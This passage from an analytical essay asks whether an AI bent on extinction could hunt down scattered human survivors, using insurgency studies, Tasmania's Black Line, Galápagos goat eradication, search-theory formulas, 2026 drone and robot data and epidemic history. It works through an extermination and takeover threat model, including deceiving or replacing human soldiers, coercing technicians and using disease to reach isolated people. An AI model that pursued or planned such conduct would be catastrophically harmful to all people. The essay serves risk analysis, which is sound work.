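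They also compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division had one armoured vehicle for every ten soldiers, and the 101st Air Assault Division had one vehicle, usually unarmoured, for every 68. The 101st sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot. The larger task force that included the 4th averaged 169, mostly in vehicles. One soldier from the 101st said it was impossible to make "eye/hand" contact at 20 or 30 miles an hour.

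Lyall and Wilson judged the 101st a relative success and the 4th a relative failure, even though the 101st had only about three soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants and the 4th had about ten. This is another reason to doubt that a fixed ratio of troops to inhabitants determines the outcome of these wars. The comparison is only suggestive, because the 4th had the harder job of holding Saddam Hussein's home region, and much of the evidence comes from 25 American soldiers and marines describing their own work.

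Armies need villagers' trust because they want villagers to point out the rebels among them and then live peacefully under the government. An AI trying to cause extinction would want neither, so even if the study shows machines doing badly because they cannot win people's trust, an AI that relied on machines might not do badly for the same reason.

### Pacifying and exterminating

A counterinsurgent wants a living population that obeys the law and pays taxes. Lyall and Wilson therefore score each war by its political result. A government wins if it destroys the rebel organisation or ends the war without concessions, and loses if it grants all or nearly all of the rebels' demands. By this standard the United States lost in Vietnam, although its forces could have kept killing people there for years.

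Insurgents usually need to make continuing the war not worth the trouble for the government, rather than impossible. Metz (2024), in *The Challenges of Next-Gen Insurgency*, points out that most insurgencies fail, and that skilful insurgents avoid military defeat and win politically and psychologically. They prolong the war until the government's supporters lose patience, and they benefit because the government must stay close to the law to keep its legitimacy. These methods would not work for scattered farmers against an AI that had no voters, no allies to embarrass and no interest in governing them.

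Fearon and Laitin describe how hard it is for even a rich, modern army to separate rebels from everyone else without destroying the lives of the people it is supposed to protect. An AI trying to kill everyone would not have to make that distinction. It would also not need to hold a village after destroying it, except to stop other people from moving in.

An exterminator's task is harder in other ways. Every win in Lyall and Wilson's data left large numbers of people alive on the losing side, often including some armed men in the hills. A government can accept that outcome, but an AI aiming at extinction would have to kill the survivors too.

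An AI trying to kill everyone would also lose its best source of information, which is people informing on their neighbours. *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* treats denunciation as central to civil wars, with the probable exception of some in which neither side seeks help from the other's people and everyone's identity is visible. A war to exterminate all humans would be such an exception. The AI could easily tell who was human, but nobody would have a reason to reveal where their neighbours were hiding unless the AI could persuade informers that it would spare them in return. The British in Malaya could recruit most of their police from the population they were trying to control. They could also let guerrillas surrender, which removed people from the jungle without anyone having to find them.

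### Mass violence against civilians

Some governments have come close to treating a whole population as the enemy, and researchers disagree about whether it works. The usual argument against it is that if soldiers punish the innocent as often as the guilty, staying out of the war no longer keeps anyone safe, and joining the rebels may be safer. Kalyvas makes this case in *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*. He argues that armies, especially those much stronger than their opponents, use indiscriminate violence because it takes far fewer resources than finding the guilty. Most of these armies eventually become more selective.

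Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied 197 conflicts since 1816 in which one side was at least ten times as strong as the other, to find out why the weaker side sometimes won. He concluded that guerrilla tactics defeat armies that are looking for a conventional battle. He expected strong states to do better against guerrillas when they attacked the civilians who fed and hid them, a strategy he called barbarism. But he thought that winning militarily in this way often harmed those states politically. France largely broke the rebel organisation in Algiers in 1957, partly through torture, but still gave up Algeria five years later.

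Alexander Downes argued in 2007 that mass violence can defeat guerrillas when the population that supports them is small, the area is limited and no outside help gets in. His main example was the South African War of 1899 to 1902, in which Britain fought two Boer republics. British troops burned some 30,000 farms, divided the country with thousands of small forts and barbed wire, and held Boer civilians in camps where about 28,000 died, most of them children. At least 14,000 black Africans died in separate camps. Britain had around 250,000 soldiers in South Africa at the peak, roughly as many as the entire Boer population.

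Britain won the Second Boer War, but about 20,000 Boer fighters were still at large after two and a half years. They surrendered because their leaders accepted terms, which included money for rebuilding and a promise of eventual self-government. If they had expected the British to kill them, they would have had every reason not to surrender.

Downes's conditions only partly fit the survivors of an AI attack. Nobody could send them help, and they would have no friendly country to retreat to. But hundreds of millions of people on several continents are not a small population, nor do they live in a limited area. Killing would gradually make the population small without reducing the area.

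Kalyvas's objection would carry less weight against an AI, because mass violence backfires mainly by turning neutral people into enemies, and in a war of extermination no one is neutral. More people would resist or hide, but this would matter little unless they could damage the AI's machines or supplies.

The statistics on insurgencies also leave out some of the closest precedents for extermination, which have to be studied through the history of particular places. Lyall and Wilson acknowledge that their list of nineteenth-century wars is too short, especially if it omits rebels whose whole society the government destroyed. Including those cases might raise the governments' already very high success rates for that century.

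### Tasmania

When British colonists landed in Tasmania in 1803, probably between 3,000 and 7,000 Aboriginal people lived there. If there were 5,000, each had about 13 square kilometres, close to what each survivor would have if a disaster killed 99.9 percent of humanity and the rest spread out evenly.

War broke out in the 1820s, as settlers grazed sheep on the best hunting grounds. Aboriginal bands attacked isolated huts by day and killed more than 200 colonists. Colonists attacked Aboriginal camps at night, when they could find them by their fires, and killed at least several hundred people. Governor George Arthur declared martial law in 1828 and later offered five pounds for each Aboriginal adult captured alive.

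In October 1830 Arthur tried to clear the settled districts in a single sweep, known as the Black Line. About 2,200 soldiers, settlers and convicts, nearly a tenth of the colony's population, formed a line about 300 kilometres long. They moved south-east for seven weeks, trying to drive the Aboriginal people onto a peninsula with a narrow neck. They captured a man and a boy and killed two other people. The operation cost around £30,000, roughly half the colony's annual spending.

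Spaced evenly, the men would have started 136 metres apart, in steep and wooded country. The men had to sleep, and their fires and shouting showed where they were. People who had known the land all their lives slipped through the gaps. There were also far fewer people to catch than the colonists imagined, and many of them were elsewhere.

A much smaller party succeeded where the Line had failed. George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, spent several years walking through the bush with Aboriginal companions, including a young woman named Truganini. His companions could find the remaining groups and speak to them. On the last day of 1831 he met the 26 survivors of the two peoples the settlers feared most, only one of them a child. They agreed to go with him, apparently because he had promised they would be safe and might return to their own country.

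By 1835 Robinson had persuaded or forced nearly everyone to leave the main island. The government settled about 200 people on Flinders Island, where most of them died, largely of chest infections. In 1847 it moved the last 47 back to Tasmania. Truganini died in 1876, and for a long time Europeans wrongly called her the last of her people. Much of the present community descends from Aboriginal women who lived with seal hunters on other small islands. In the 2021 census, about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander.

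Supporters of the argument from dispersal can cite the Black Line, in which a force several times larger than the population it was hunting caught almost nobody on an island smaller than Ireland. The survivors finally came in after people talked to them, with the help of guides from the survivors' own side. An AI could copy this method only if it could convince people that surrender was safe. Even after those survivors came in, a few families on islands that the colonists had little interest in kept the population from dying out.

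The other side can answer that escaping from the Line saved hardly anyone. The colonists didn't need a successful sweep, because they stayed and occupied the land that fed the Aboriginal Tasmanians. They killed some of them each year and took women and children away, so too few babies were born to replace the dead. Historians disagree about how much of the decline before 1830 was due to killing and how much to disease or the abduction of women, but these losses made each other worse. Some also think the Line, though it had only four victims, frightened the remaining bands into accepting Robinson's offer. The colonists did all this in about thirty years, with muskets and without a consistent policy of killing everyone.

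Tasmania is a poor model for the early stages of a worldwide hunt. By 1830 the colonists outnumbered Aboriginal people by dozens to one, and ships brought more settlers every year. An AI facing 390 million survivors would not start with anything like that numerical advantage unless it had built an enormous number of machines. Tasmania is a better model for the final stage, because by then only a few hundred Aboriginal people were left and the colonists could eventually follow them anywhere they went.

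### Which difficulties an AI would share

Some of the problems that wear armies down in counterinsurgency come from the land and the people they are looking for, and others come from the armies themselves. An AI would face the problems that come from the land and the people whatever its goals were.

| Difficulty | For a government | For an AI set on extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and rough ground | Slows troops and favours small bands | Remains |
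| Concealment | Most patrols find nobody | Remains, with few or no willing informers |
| Supply | Long lines of fuel and parts, which need guards | Remains, and worsens if the AI has wrecked roads and power |
| Holding ground | Needs a lasting presence to govern | Remains in part, to stop people returning |
| Telling rebels from civilians | Often the central problem | Disappears |
| Legitimacy | Abuses cost it support at home and abroad | Disappears once nobody can remove it |
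| Morale and casualties | Soldiers tire, desert and die | Disappears if machines do the work |
| Restraint | Law and conscience rule out some methods | Disappears |

The difficulties in the lower half of the table explain many of the best-known defeats of strong states. France left Algeria and the United States left Vietnam because the wars had lost too much support at home, though their armies could still fight. The record of insurgent victories since 1918 therefore makes scattered people look safer from an AI than they would be. The failed patrols in Vietnam and the gaps in the Black Line are better evidence for the third premise, because terrain and concealment caused them and they would have occurred under any government.

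Morale and restraint stop being obstacles only if the AI does not need people. An AI that took power through human armies, by deceiving or paying them, would depend on its soldiers. They might refuse an order to kill villagers, and they would certainly refuse to help kill the last humans if they understood that they would die too. The AI would have to hide its aim from them or replace them before it reached the remote villages.

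## Machines that search for survivors

An AI that used drones and robots instead of soldiers would not have to pay them, and they would not desert or refuse orders. Armies train each recruit for months, but software that works on one machine works on every identical machine, and a factory can build thousands a day. Some people cite these advantages in reply to the argument from dispersal, and conclude that the number of soldiers is the wrong measure of how hard an extermination would be.

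The reply is right about wages and morale, but machines also have to stop operating at times. A small electric drone flies for perhaps half an hour before somebody has to change or charge its battery. How much machines would help an AI depends on how quickly they could find the hardest people to find, and on whether the AI could keep the machines running without human help.

### How long a search takes

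A detection rate is the chance per unit of time that a searcher finds a given person or group. Suppose that everyone has the same detection rate, r. The share of people the searchers have not yet found after time t is

e^(−rt)

where e is about 2.718. On average it takes a time of 1/r to find someone, which we can call one search time. After one search time 37 percent of people are still hidden, and after two, 14 percent.

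Each tenfold reduction takes about 2.3 search times, whether from a billion people to 100 million or from 50,000 to 5,000. Going from a billion to 5,000, the forecasting tournament's threshold for extinction, takes about 12 search times. Finding the last person takes about 21. This weakens the argument from dispersal. The last few thousand people might each have an area the size of a small country to themselves, but if searchers had been looking everywhere from the start, each further tenfold reduction would take no longer than the first.

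The formula comes from search theory, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy during the Second World War. If searchers look at random, r is the area they can examine in an hour divided by the total area where people might be. Twice as many machines would therefore halve the search time. A sweep that never covered the same ground twice would be faster and could finish in a single search time, but only if it missed nobody and nobody slipped back into the area already searched. The colonists who formed the Black Line in Tasmania attempted such a sweep, but they missed people, and people slipped back behind them.

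### When some people are harder to find

People would not all be equally easy to find. A family with a wheat field beside a main road might have a detection rate thousands of times higher than a family living under thick forest. Statisticians often describe this kind of variation with a gamma distribution, which has a "shape" number, k. The lower k is, the more the rates differ. The share of people not yet found is then

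(1 + t/k)^(−k)

where t is measured in search times, and one search time is now 1 divided by the average detection rate. When k is 1, the formula becomes 1/(1 + t).

| How much detection rates vary | Search times needed to go from one billion people to 5,000 |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 12 |
| k = 10 | 24 |
| k = 4 | 81 |
| k = 2 | 890 |
| k = 1 | 200,000 |

The average detection rate is the same in every row. The difference comes from a small number of very well-hidden people. When k is 1, about one person in ten has less than a tenth of the average detection rate, and about one in a hundred has less than a hundredth of it.

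Searchers find the exposed people first, so those who remain are increasingly hard to find. With k at 1, only 1 percent are left after 99 search times, and their average detection rate is a hundredth of the original population's. Because there are also a hundredth as many people to find, the machines find them 10,000 times more slowly than at the start. Almost all of the 200,000 search times go to finding people who were hard to find from the beginning.

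The last row of the table probably overstates how safe survivors would be. It uses a gamma distribution, which allows detection rates arbitrarily close to zero, so it includes a few people with almost no chance of ever being seen. Nobody who has to eat, drink and keep warm is that well hidden. If the lowest detection rate were a hundredth of the average, the reduction to 5,000 survivors could take at most about 1,200 search times. Nobody has measured how detection rates would vary among real survivors, so the formulas give a range rather than a forecast.

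A search time also has no fixed length. If it were a year, 12 search times would take 12 years, and 200,000 would take about as long as our species has existed. An AI with enough machines to cut the search time to an hour would need 12 hours for 12 search times and about 23 years for 200,000.

### When births outpace losses

Survivors would also have children. If everyone had the same detection rate, births would only slow the decline, as long as the searchers found people faster than the population grew. If detection rates varied widely, the rate at which the searchers found people would fall over time and might drop below the birth rate. The population would then grow again while the search continued.

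The table shows how this would work if k is 1, the starting population is one billion, natural growth is 1 percent a year, and children are as well hidden as their parents.

| Length of one search time | Time to reach 5,000 people without births | Lowest population with births |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 200,000 years | 27 million |
| One day | 550 years | 74,000 |
| One hour | 23 years | 3,100 |

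If we include births, the population reaches its lowest point about a century after the search begins, whichever search time we choose. The smallest of these populations is 3,100, which is within the range that some researchers think could last for many generations, but humanity would already be extinct by the tournament's definition.

A population in hiding may not be able to grow by 1 percent a year, because people would have to avoid the open fields and large settlements that make it easier to feed children and find partners. If deaths from hunger and illness matched births, the population would never recover, even if the machines found people very slowly.

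### The goats of the Galápagos

Conservationists have a lot of practice at removing every member of a large, breeding, scattered population. Goats that people brought to the Galápagos Islands stripped the vegetation that giant tortoises and other native animals depended on. In 1997 the national park and a research foundation began planning Project Isabela to remove the goats from several islands.

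On Santiago, a Galápagos island of 585 square kilometres, hunters removed 79,579 goats in four and a half years at a cost of $6.1 million. *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* (Carrion, Donlan and colleagues, 2011) reports that the last 1,000 goats, 1.3 percent of the total, took a year and a half and cost $2 million, about a third of both the time and the money. Most goats cost between $10 and $100 to remove, but the final ones cost more than $10,000 each. Linda Cayot, who worked on the project, said in Modern Farmer's *Exterminating the Goats of Galapagos* (2013) that the last 5 percent took as much effort as the first 95 percent.

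The cost per goat rose because there were fewer goats to find. The hunters spent roughly $1.4 million a year before they reached the last 1,000 goats and slightly less from then on.

The hunters found the last goats faster than either search formula predicts. If every goat had the same constant detection rate, finding the last 1,000 would have taken about 61 percent of the total time. With k at 1, it would have taken 99.9 percent. It took 33 percent, even though the goats were breeding, because the hunters changed their methods. They began on foot, and in 2004 they added helicopters and "Judas goats", which wore radio collars and led the hunters to other goats because goats seek company. National Geographic's *Galápagos Monday* credits Judas goats with exposing the last 1,174.

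An AI could also learn during a search, so neither formula gives a minimum search time. People also seek company, and small groups that never meet are likely to die out eventually, but each visit between groups would give searchers a chance to find both.

Project Isabela then moved to a much larger island, also called Isabela, where hunters in helicopters did most of the hunting. They removed 62,818 goats in two years for $4.1 million. Carrion and colleagues note that this was $9 a hectare, compared with $110 on Santiago, and conclude that hunting from the air is far cheaper. That comparison exaggerates the savings, because Isabela had only about a tenth as many goats per hectare. The cost per goat fell by just a fifth, from $81 to $65. A few goats were still alive in the south of the island, near a small town.

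It was also hard to tell when all the goats were gone. Officials wrongly declared the island of Pinta free of goats in 1985 and again in 1990. Fishermen had released three goats there in 1959, and within 15 years there were tens of thousands. On Santiago, hunters and dogs searched the whole island again a year after the last kill to make sure none were left. Cruz, Carrion and colleagues (2009), in *Bio-Economics of Large-Scale Eradication of Feral Goats From Santiago Island, Galápagos*, argue that an island's size no longer limits these campaigns, and that the remaining difficulties include sparse populations and confirming that no animals are left. An AI trying to kill every human would have the same difficulty, and would have to keep searching long after it stopped finding anyone.

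People also deliberately brought goats back at least nine times, according to Carrion and colleagues. Some of these people were fishermen who were angry with the park. Six goats that somebody released on Santiago in 2009 cost over $32,000 to monitor and remove. Human survivors could walk back into cleared land without anyone's help.

Some animals are much harder to clear than others. According to *Project Isabela*, a timeline on the Galápagos Conservancy's website, hunters removed more than 18,000 pigs from Santiago in a programme that began over a decade before Project Isabela and ended in 2000. The pig campaign took more than twice as long as the goat campaign and removed less than a quarter as many animals, although the two also differed in funding and equipment.

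At the project's costs per hectare, searching all the land outside Antarctica would cost about $120 billion to $1.5 trillion. Even the higher figure is less than the world's annual military spending. An AI that had taken over the world economy could afford it many times over.

The real cost would probably be much higher, because people, unlike goats, could understand that they were being hunted, warn other groups and damage helicopters. The sea also kept the goats from leaving, and campaigns on continents have a much worse record. Australia still has millions of rabbits after well over a century of shooting, fencing and poisoning. Still, the goat campaign shows that an extremely thorough search can be affordable, which weakens the argument from dispersal when it relies on cost alone.

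### Fields, smoke and herds

Most survivors of an infrastructure attack would survive because they farm, and farms are easy to see. At a tonne of grain per hectare, a village of 500 needs about 1.7 square kilometres of crops. Anyone can download satellite images that show details ten metres across, which is enough to pick out a single family's plot. An AI would also have the United Nations' map of where people live to start from.

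Farmers could not easily hide after an attack either. Abandoned fields turn to weeds and scrub within a few years, so the fields that people still worked would stand out more. Cooking fires make smoke, and herds have to come to water. Most survivors would probably have high and fairly similar detection rates, so a search would go quickly.

Some people would be much harder to see. Cloud covers parts of the wet tropics for much of the year, and a few cassava plants under trees look a lot like the surrounding forest. People who hunt, fish and gather need no fields. But wild food supports far fewer people than farming does. The whole world had only a few million people before agriculture, and most of today's farmers would not know how to live by foraging.

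Even a small hidden minority would still make the search take much longer. If the 390 million survivors in the middle estimate were all equally visible farmers, a search would reduce them to 5,000 in about 11 search times. But suppose one in a hundred, or 3.9 million people, lived out of sight and had a hundredth of the farmers' detection rate. After 20 search times the machines would have found practically all the farmers, but 3.2 million of the hidden people would remain. Reducing the survivors to 5,000 would then take about 670 search times, roughly sixty times as long as if they were all farmers.

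The visibility of farms is therefore a strong objection to the claim that hundreds of millions of people would be safe from a determined search, but a weaker one to the claim that a few thousand would be, because those few thousand would not be a random sample of farmers.

### Drones in 2026

Ukraine's wartime drone production gives the best idea of how many flying machines a country can make. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July that Ukraine was producing 10 million drones a year and aimed to reach 20 million with foreign support, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). At that rate, Ukraine makes one drone a year for every 39 survivors in the middle estimate, with well under 1 percent of the world's economy.

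Most of these drones are small, fly no more than a few tens of kilometres and make only one trip. Long-range drones are far scarcer: Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) put their production at about 300 a day in August, or 110,000 a year, roughly 1 percent of the total. Their range is growing quickly, and *Ukraine wants a US drone factory producing long-range weapons* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a plan for drones that could fly 10,000 kilometres by 2027. Few villages are further than that from the nearest industrial region, so distance alone will soon protect very few people.

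Large numbers of drones have not given either side in Ukraine complete control of the ground. Korshak (2026), in *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help*, reported that a senior defence ministry official said in June that four million drones a year was not close to enough for the targets Ukrainian forces were finding. Those targets were soldiers and equipment, mostly along a front of a little over 1,000 kilometres. Soldiers dig in, jam radio signals and shoot drones down. Unarmed farmers could do much less, but a search for farmers would cover whole continents.

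The drones also depend on people at every stage. Workers assemble them from parts that come largely from Chinese factories, and soldiers carry them forward, charge them, launch them and steer most of them. Ukraine's output is good evidence that an industrial society can make enormous numbers of drones, but we can't infer from it how many an AI could make after wrecking that society.

### Robots in 2026

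Robots with hands would be useful in a search mainly for support work, such as changing batteries, replacing worn parts and building new machines. They improved very quickly in 2026 but still fail at many household jobs.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* tested whether general-purpose AI models could control a simulated humanoid robot. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep its notes and code. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of these 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

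Results varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano and at fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and none put any laundry into a washing machine. Repair work also often involves soft, slippery and awkward objects like these.

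Robots do better at narrow jobs in places people have prepared for them. In the same month, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) calls the company's most capable model for controlling robots. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed, succeeding 96 percent of the time. The Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026) notes that Google did not disclose how long the trial lasted or how many attempts it included.

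A 96 percent success rate is less impressive when a job has many steps. If a repair took 17 steps and a mistake at any step ruined it, a robot that got each step right 96 percent of the time would finish only half its repairs. Robots can often try again, but some mistakes can't be undone, such as dropping a part into a running turbine. The same model did worse on other tasks, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). It closed a toolbox lid in 93 percent of attempts, moved a hanging cup to a table in 75 percent, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 percent. The previous model never succeeded at closing the lid or sweeping.

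Cost and speed are further limits. On a leading test with real robots, the best general-purpose model fully completed one in ten of the hardest tasks, according to *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems. Each success took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground also found that the odds of the best system beating a fixed older one had risen more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the year before. If the faster pace continued for a year, the best system would finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks, taking about three minutes and $12 for each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter.

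Other tests also show rapid change. In August 2025 Anthropic's best model could not work out how to connect to a robot dog. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) found in *Project Fetch* that a newer model, working alone, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at the tasks human teams had completed in that experiment. They added that language models were far from having solved robotics. Three months of very fast progress is too short a record to extrapolate from with confidence, but relying on robots to stay clumsy for long would be a mistake.

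### Power, repair and factories

Today's AI cannot keep itself running. Its computers need a constant supply of electricity, which depends on fuel deliveries, cooling water and engineers. Hardware also breaks often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults, most of them in the hardware, interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Technicians replaced the broken parts with new ones that other people had made.

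Chips are probably the hardest part to make without people. The most advanced ones come from a few factories, mainly in Taiwan, and the machines that print them contain more than 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. An AI could stockpile chips, solar panels and batteries before it attacked. Solar panels last for decades, but the electronics that connect them often fail after 10 or 15 years, and batteries wear out sooner.

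An AI that could not replace its machines could do only a limited amount of searching before they all broke down. If the machines lasted two years on average, their total searching could not exceed what the full starting fleet could do in two years. The table applies this limit to the middle estimate of 390 million survivors, ignoring births.

| Search time at the start | Total search times before the machines wear out | Survivors if everyone is equally easy to find | Survivors if k = 1 |
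|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2 | 53 million | 130 million |
| One month | 24 | Probably none | 16 million |
| One day | 730 | Probably none | 530,000 |

If some people hide much better than others, an AI with only a stockpile of machines would leave a large population alive, even with a search time of one day. Factories that run without people matter more than the number of machines the AI starts with, because they would let the search continue indefinitely.

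The online essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI could destroy humanity and itself without robots, or rule over people without them, but could not run a world without people unless robots could build more robots. Its guess is that building an economy of such robots might take about a year, with chip factories the main difficulty. In the meantime, other countries could see the construction and attack it, and the AI would depend on a few data centres and an electricity supply that people could cut off.

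The guess of a year looks optimistic, since experienced companies take several years to build a single chip factory, even with human workers and a functioning world economy to supply them. The point about visibility is stronger, but it assumes the AI has to build in secret. It might not need to, because companies already want robots that can do factory and maintenance work, and they would openly build automated mines, power stations and chip plants for profit. An AI that waited for them to finish could then take over the facilities it needed.

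An AI that did not wait could force people to do the maintenance. It would have to keep engineers and technicians alive, along with the people who grew their food and made their tools, and possibly their families. Humanity would survive for as long as this lasted, and the workers would know how to sabotage the machines and have a strong motive to do so.

Scattered farmers could outlast an AI that attacked infrastructure in 2026, because people still run the industries that supply the AI's power, drones and chips. If it attacked after robots had learned to run those industries, being scattered would no longer protect the farmers.

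### How people might respond

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an exercise that the RAND Corporation ran four times in spring 2025 to see how American officials might react to an AI that took over machines. The players, who included current and former officials as well as policy analysts, acted as the president's senior security advisers. They first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

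The players lost time trying to work out who was behind the attack. They wanted to prepare for war if it was China, but to get China's help closing networks and stopping the spread if it was an AI, and they could not do both. In every run they wanted to shut down the machines and infrastructure most at risk, but they did not know which these were or whether the government could shut them down. Some suggested building physical off switches into machines in advance, since an AI that controlled a machine's software might ignore a command to stop.

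Once the players knew they were facing an AI, they looked for ways to attack it, from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought that by then it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively because the AI had spread so far. They wanted backups for essential services such as food, finance and health care. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet systems they would need to coordinate any response.

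The most drastic of these options could do some of the same damage as an infrastructure attack. If a government chose it, people who grow their own food would lose the least. They would also gain the most if it left the AI unable to make or repair machines.

In two of the runs, the players could not agree on what ordinary people should do. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others worried that civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis, or make the damage worse. This disagreement would matter less to survivors in a remote valley, who would have little use for the machines but also little chance of reaching the power stations and factories that supply them.

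The exercise was meant to find gaps in preparation, not to predict events. Its scenario covered only about a week, during which the government, the armed forces and the technology companies were all still working. Years after a collapse, survivors would have none of these. People would have the best chance of disabling the machines early, while the AI still needed human workers to keep them running.

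## Whether disease could reach isolated people

An AI that spread a contagious disease would not have to find its victims, because they would infect one another. A trader might catch it in a market town and infect a cousin, who would take it home to a village the AI had never located. This directly challenges premise 3 of the argument from dispersal, which holds that killing scattered survivors would take a separate and resource-intensive effort.

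The argument that disease would reach isolated people depends on somebody travelling to them. RAND's team did not rule out disease as an extinction risk, but thought humanity's survival would depend on isolated communities shutting themselves off. Past epidemics give some idea of how often such communities keep disease out.

### How isolation slows a disease

A disease's basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak can grow if R₀ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. R₀ depends on how people live as well as on the disease. A city commuter may share air with hundreds of strangers a day, while a herding family may see no outsider for weeks, so an outbreak that grows quickly in the city may die out among the herders.

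A disease that enters a village may infect nearly everyone there, so the village's best protection is to have no infectious visitors. If infectious visitors arrive at random, and a village can expect m of them over the whole epidemic, the chance that it gets none is e^(−m). The table applies this formula to a million villages of 500 people each. Their total population of 500 million is somewhat more than the 390 million survivors in the middle estimate for an infrastructure attack.

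| Infectious visitors expected per village | Villages that get none | People living in them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 368,000 | 184 million |
| 3 | 50,000 | 25 million |
| 5 | 6,700 | 3.4 million |
| 10 | 45 | 23,000 |

Cutting the number of visitors from ten to five leaves about 150 times as many villages untouched, so even badly enforced roadblocks could make a large difference if thousands of villages set them up. Some villages also get visitors every day while a few get none for years, so more would escape than the bottom row shows.

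A disease that lives only in people needs a steady supply of people who have not had it, and in a small population it soon runs out of them. The Faroe Islands had been free of measles for 65 years when a traveller brought it in 1846. About 6,000 of the 7,800 islanders caught it within months, and then it disappeared. Outbreaks on ships could end the same way. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures* notes that ships in 1918 had often been at sea so long that there was less chance of anyone still being infectious when they reached port.

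So many Faroese caught measles because hardly anyone under 65 had been exposed to it before. *The emergence of a suburban penalty during the 1918/19 influenza pandemic*, a study of Malta, describes this as a general problem for islands, where isolation keeps infections out but leaves people unusually vulnerable once one arrives.

### The two Samoas in 1918

The influenza pandemic of 1918 and 1919 killed tens of millions of people. It reached Western Samoa, then under New Zealand's control, in November 1918, when officials let passengers land from an infected ship. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) reports that between 19 and 22 percent of the population died, the worst death rate recorded for any country or territory in that pandemic. Food shortages and a lack of medical help made the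 outbreak worse.

In neighbouring American Samoa, the governor ordered a quarantine from 23 November. Everyone who arrived by sea had to wait five days under observation before landing. Influenza did not arrive until 1920, and officials recorded no deaths from it among about 8,000 people.

McLeod and colleagues compared the Samoas with other places in the region. They called a quarantine strict if officials watched all passengers and crew for at least a day before anyone could land, and incomplete if people who seemed well could go straight ashore.

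| Place | Border measures | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Strict quarantine | 0 |
| Tasmania | Strict quarantine | 0.81 |
| Mainland Australia | Strict quarantine | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | Strict quarantine, which Australia imposed | Under 10 |
| Fiji | Incomplete quarantine | 52 |
| Tahiti | Incomplete quarantine | 190 |
| New Zealand | None | 7.4 |
| Guam | None | 45 |
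| Nauru | None | 160 |
| Western Samoa | None | 220 |

Quarantine cannot explain all of these differences, because New Zealand had none and still lost fewer than one person in 100. Its people may have had more immunity from earlier outbreaks, and they were richer and had more doctors. Influenza eventually reached all four places with strict quarantine, between January 1919 and July 1921. The delay seems to have helped, perhaps because the virus had become milder, although McLeod and colleagues found little good evidence for that explanation.

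A delay could matter far more in a pandemic that threatened extinction. If a disease that lived only in people killed nearly everyone it infected, it would soon run out of hosts. A community that kept its border shut for long enough might be able to reopen it after the disease had died out.

Some of the worst losses were in small indigenous settlements. In the autumn of 1918, a mission ship brought influenza to the Inuit of Labrador, on Canada's Atlantic coast. At Okak it killed around 200 of roughly 260 people. Almost everyone fell ill at once, so nobody could fetch wood or food, and some people died of cold and hunger. The survivors abandoned the settlement. In Alaska, influenza killed 72 of about 80 people at Brevig Mission in less than a week. The village of Shishmaref, further north, posted guards on the trail and escaped the disease.

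Okak and Brevig Mission were remote, but both had regular visitors, so distance alone doesn't show that a community is isolated. They also show that a disease can do far more harm to a village than its death rate elsewhere suggests if it leaves nobody well enough to care for the sick.

### Refuges during COVID-19

Remote communities had more warning in 2020. Australia restricted travel to remote Aboriginal communities that March, and most had no outbreak until the second half of 2021. Nunavut, in the Canadian Arctic, recorded its first case in November 2020. But by May 2020 the Navajo Nation, in the south-western United States, had a higher infection rate than any American state. Many Navajo homes have no running water, and people drive long distances to the same few shops. The virus had also reached the Yanomami people of the Amazon by April. Thousands of illegal gold miners had already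 moved onto their land against their wishes, and the Yanomami could not remove them without help.

Whole states and countries also tried to keep the virus out. In *Pandemic Refuges*, Baum and Adams (2022) studied two that are not islands. Western Australia shut its border with the rest of the country for 697 days, according to *Mobility data shows effectiveness of control strategies for COVID-19*, and people inside lived fairly normally for most of that time. By mid-January 2022 it had 0.34 official COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, against 25 in the Australian state of Victoria and 255 in the United States. It kept exporting iron ore throughout the closure.

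China reported 0.39 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, though outside observers suspected an undercount. The low rate is more surprising because the pandemic began in China, which has the longest land border in the world. After two people crossed from Myanmar with the virus, officials tested more than 280,000 local residents.

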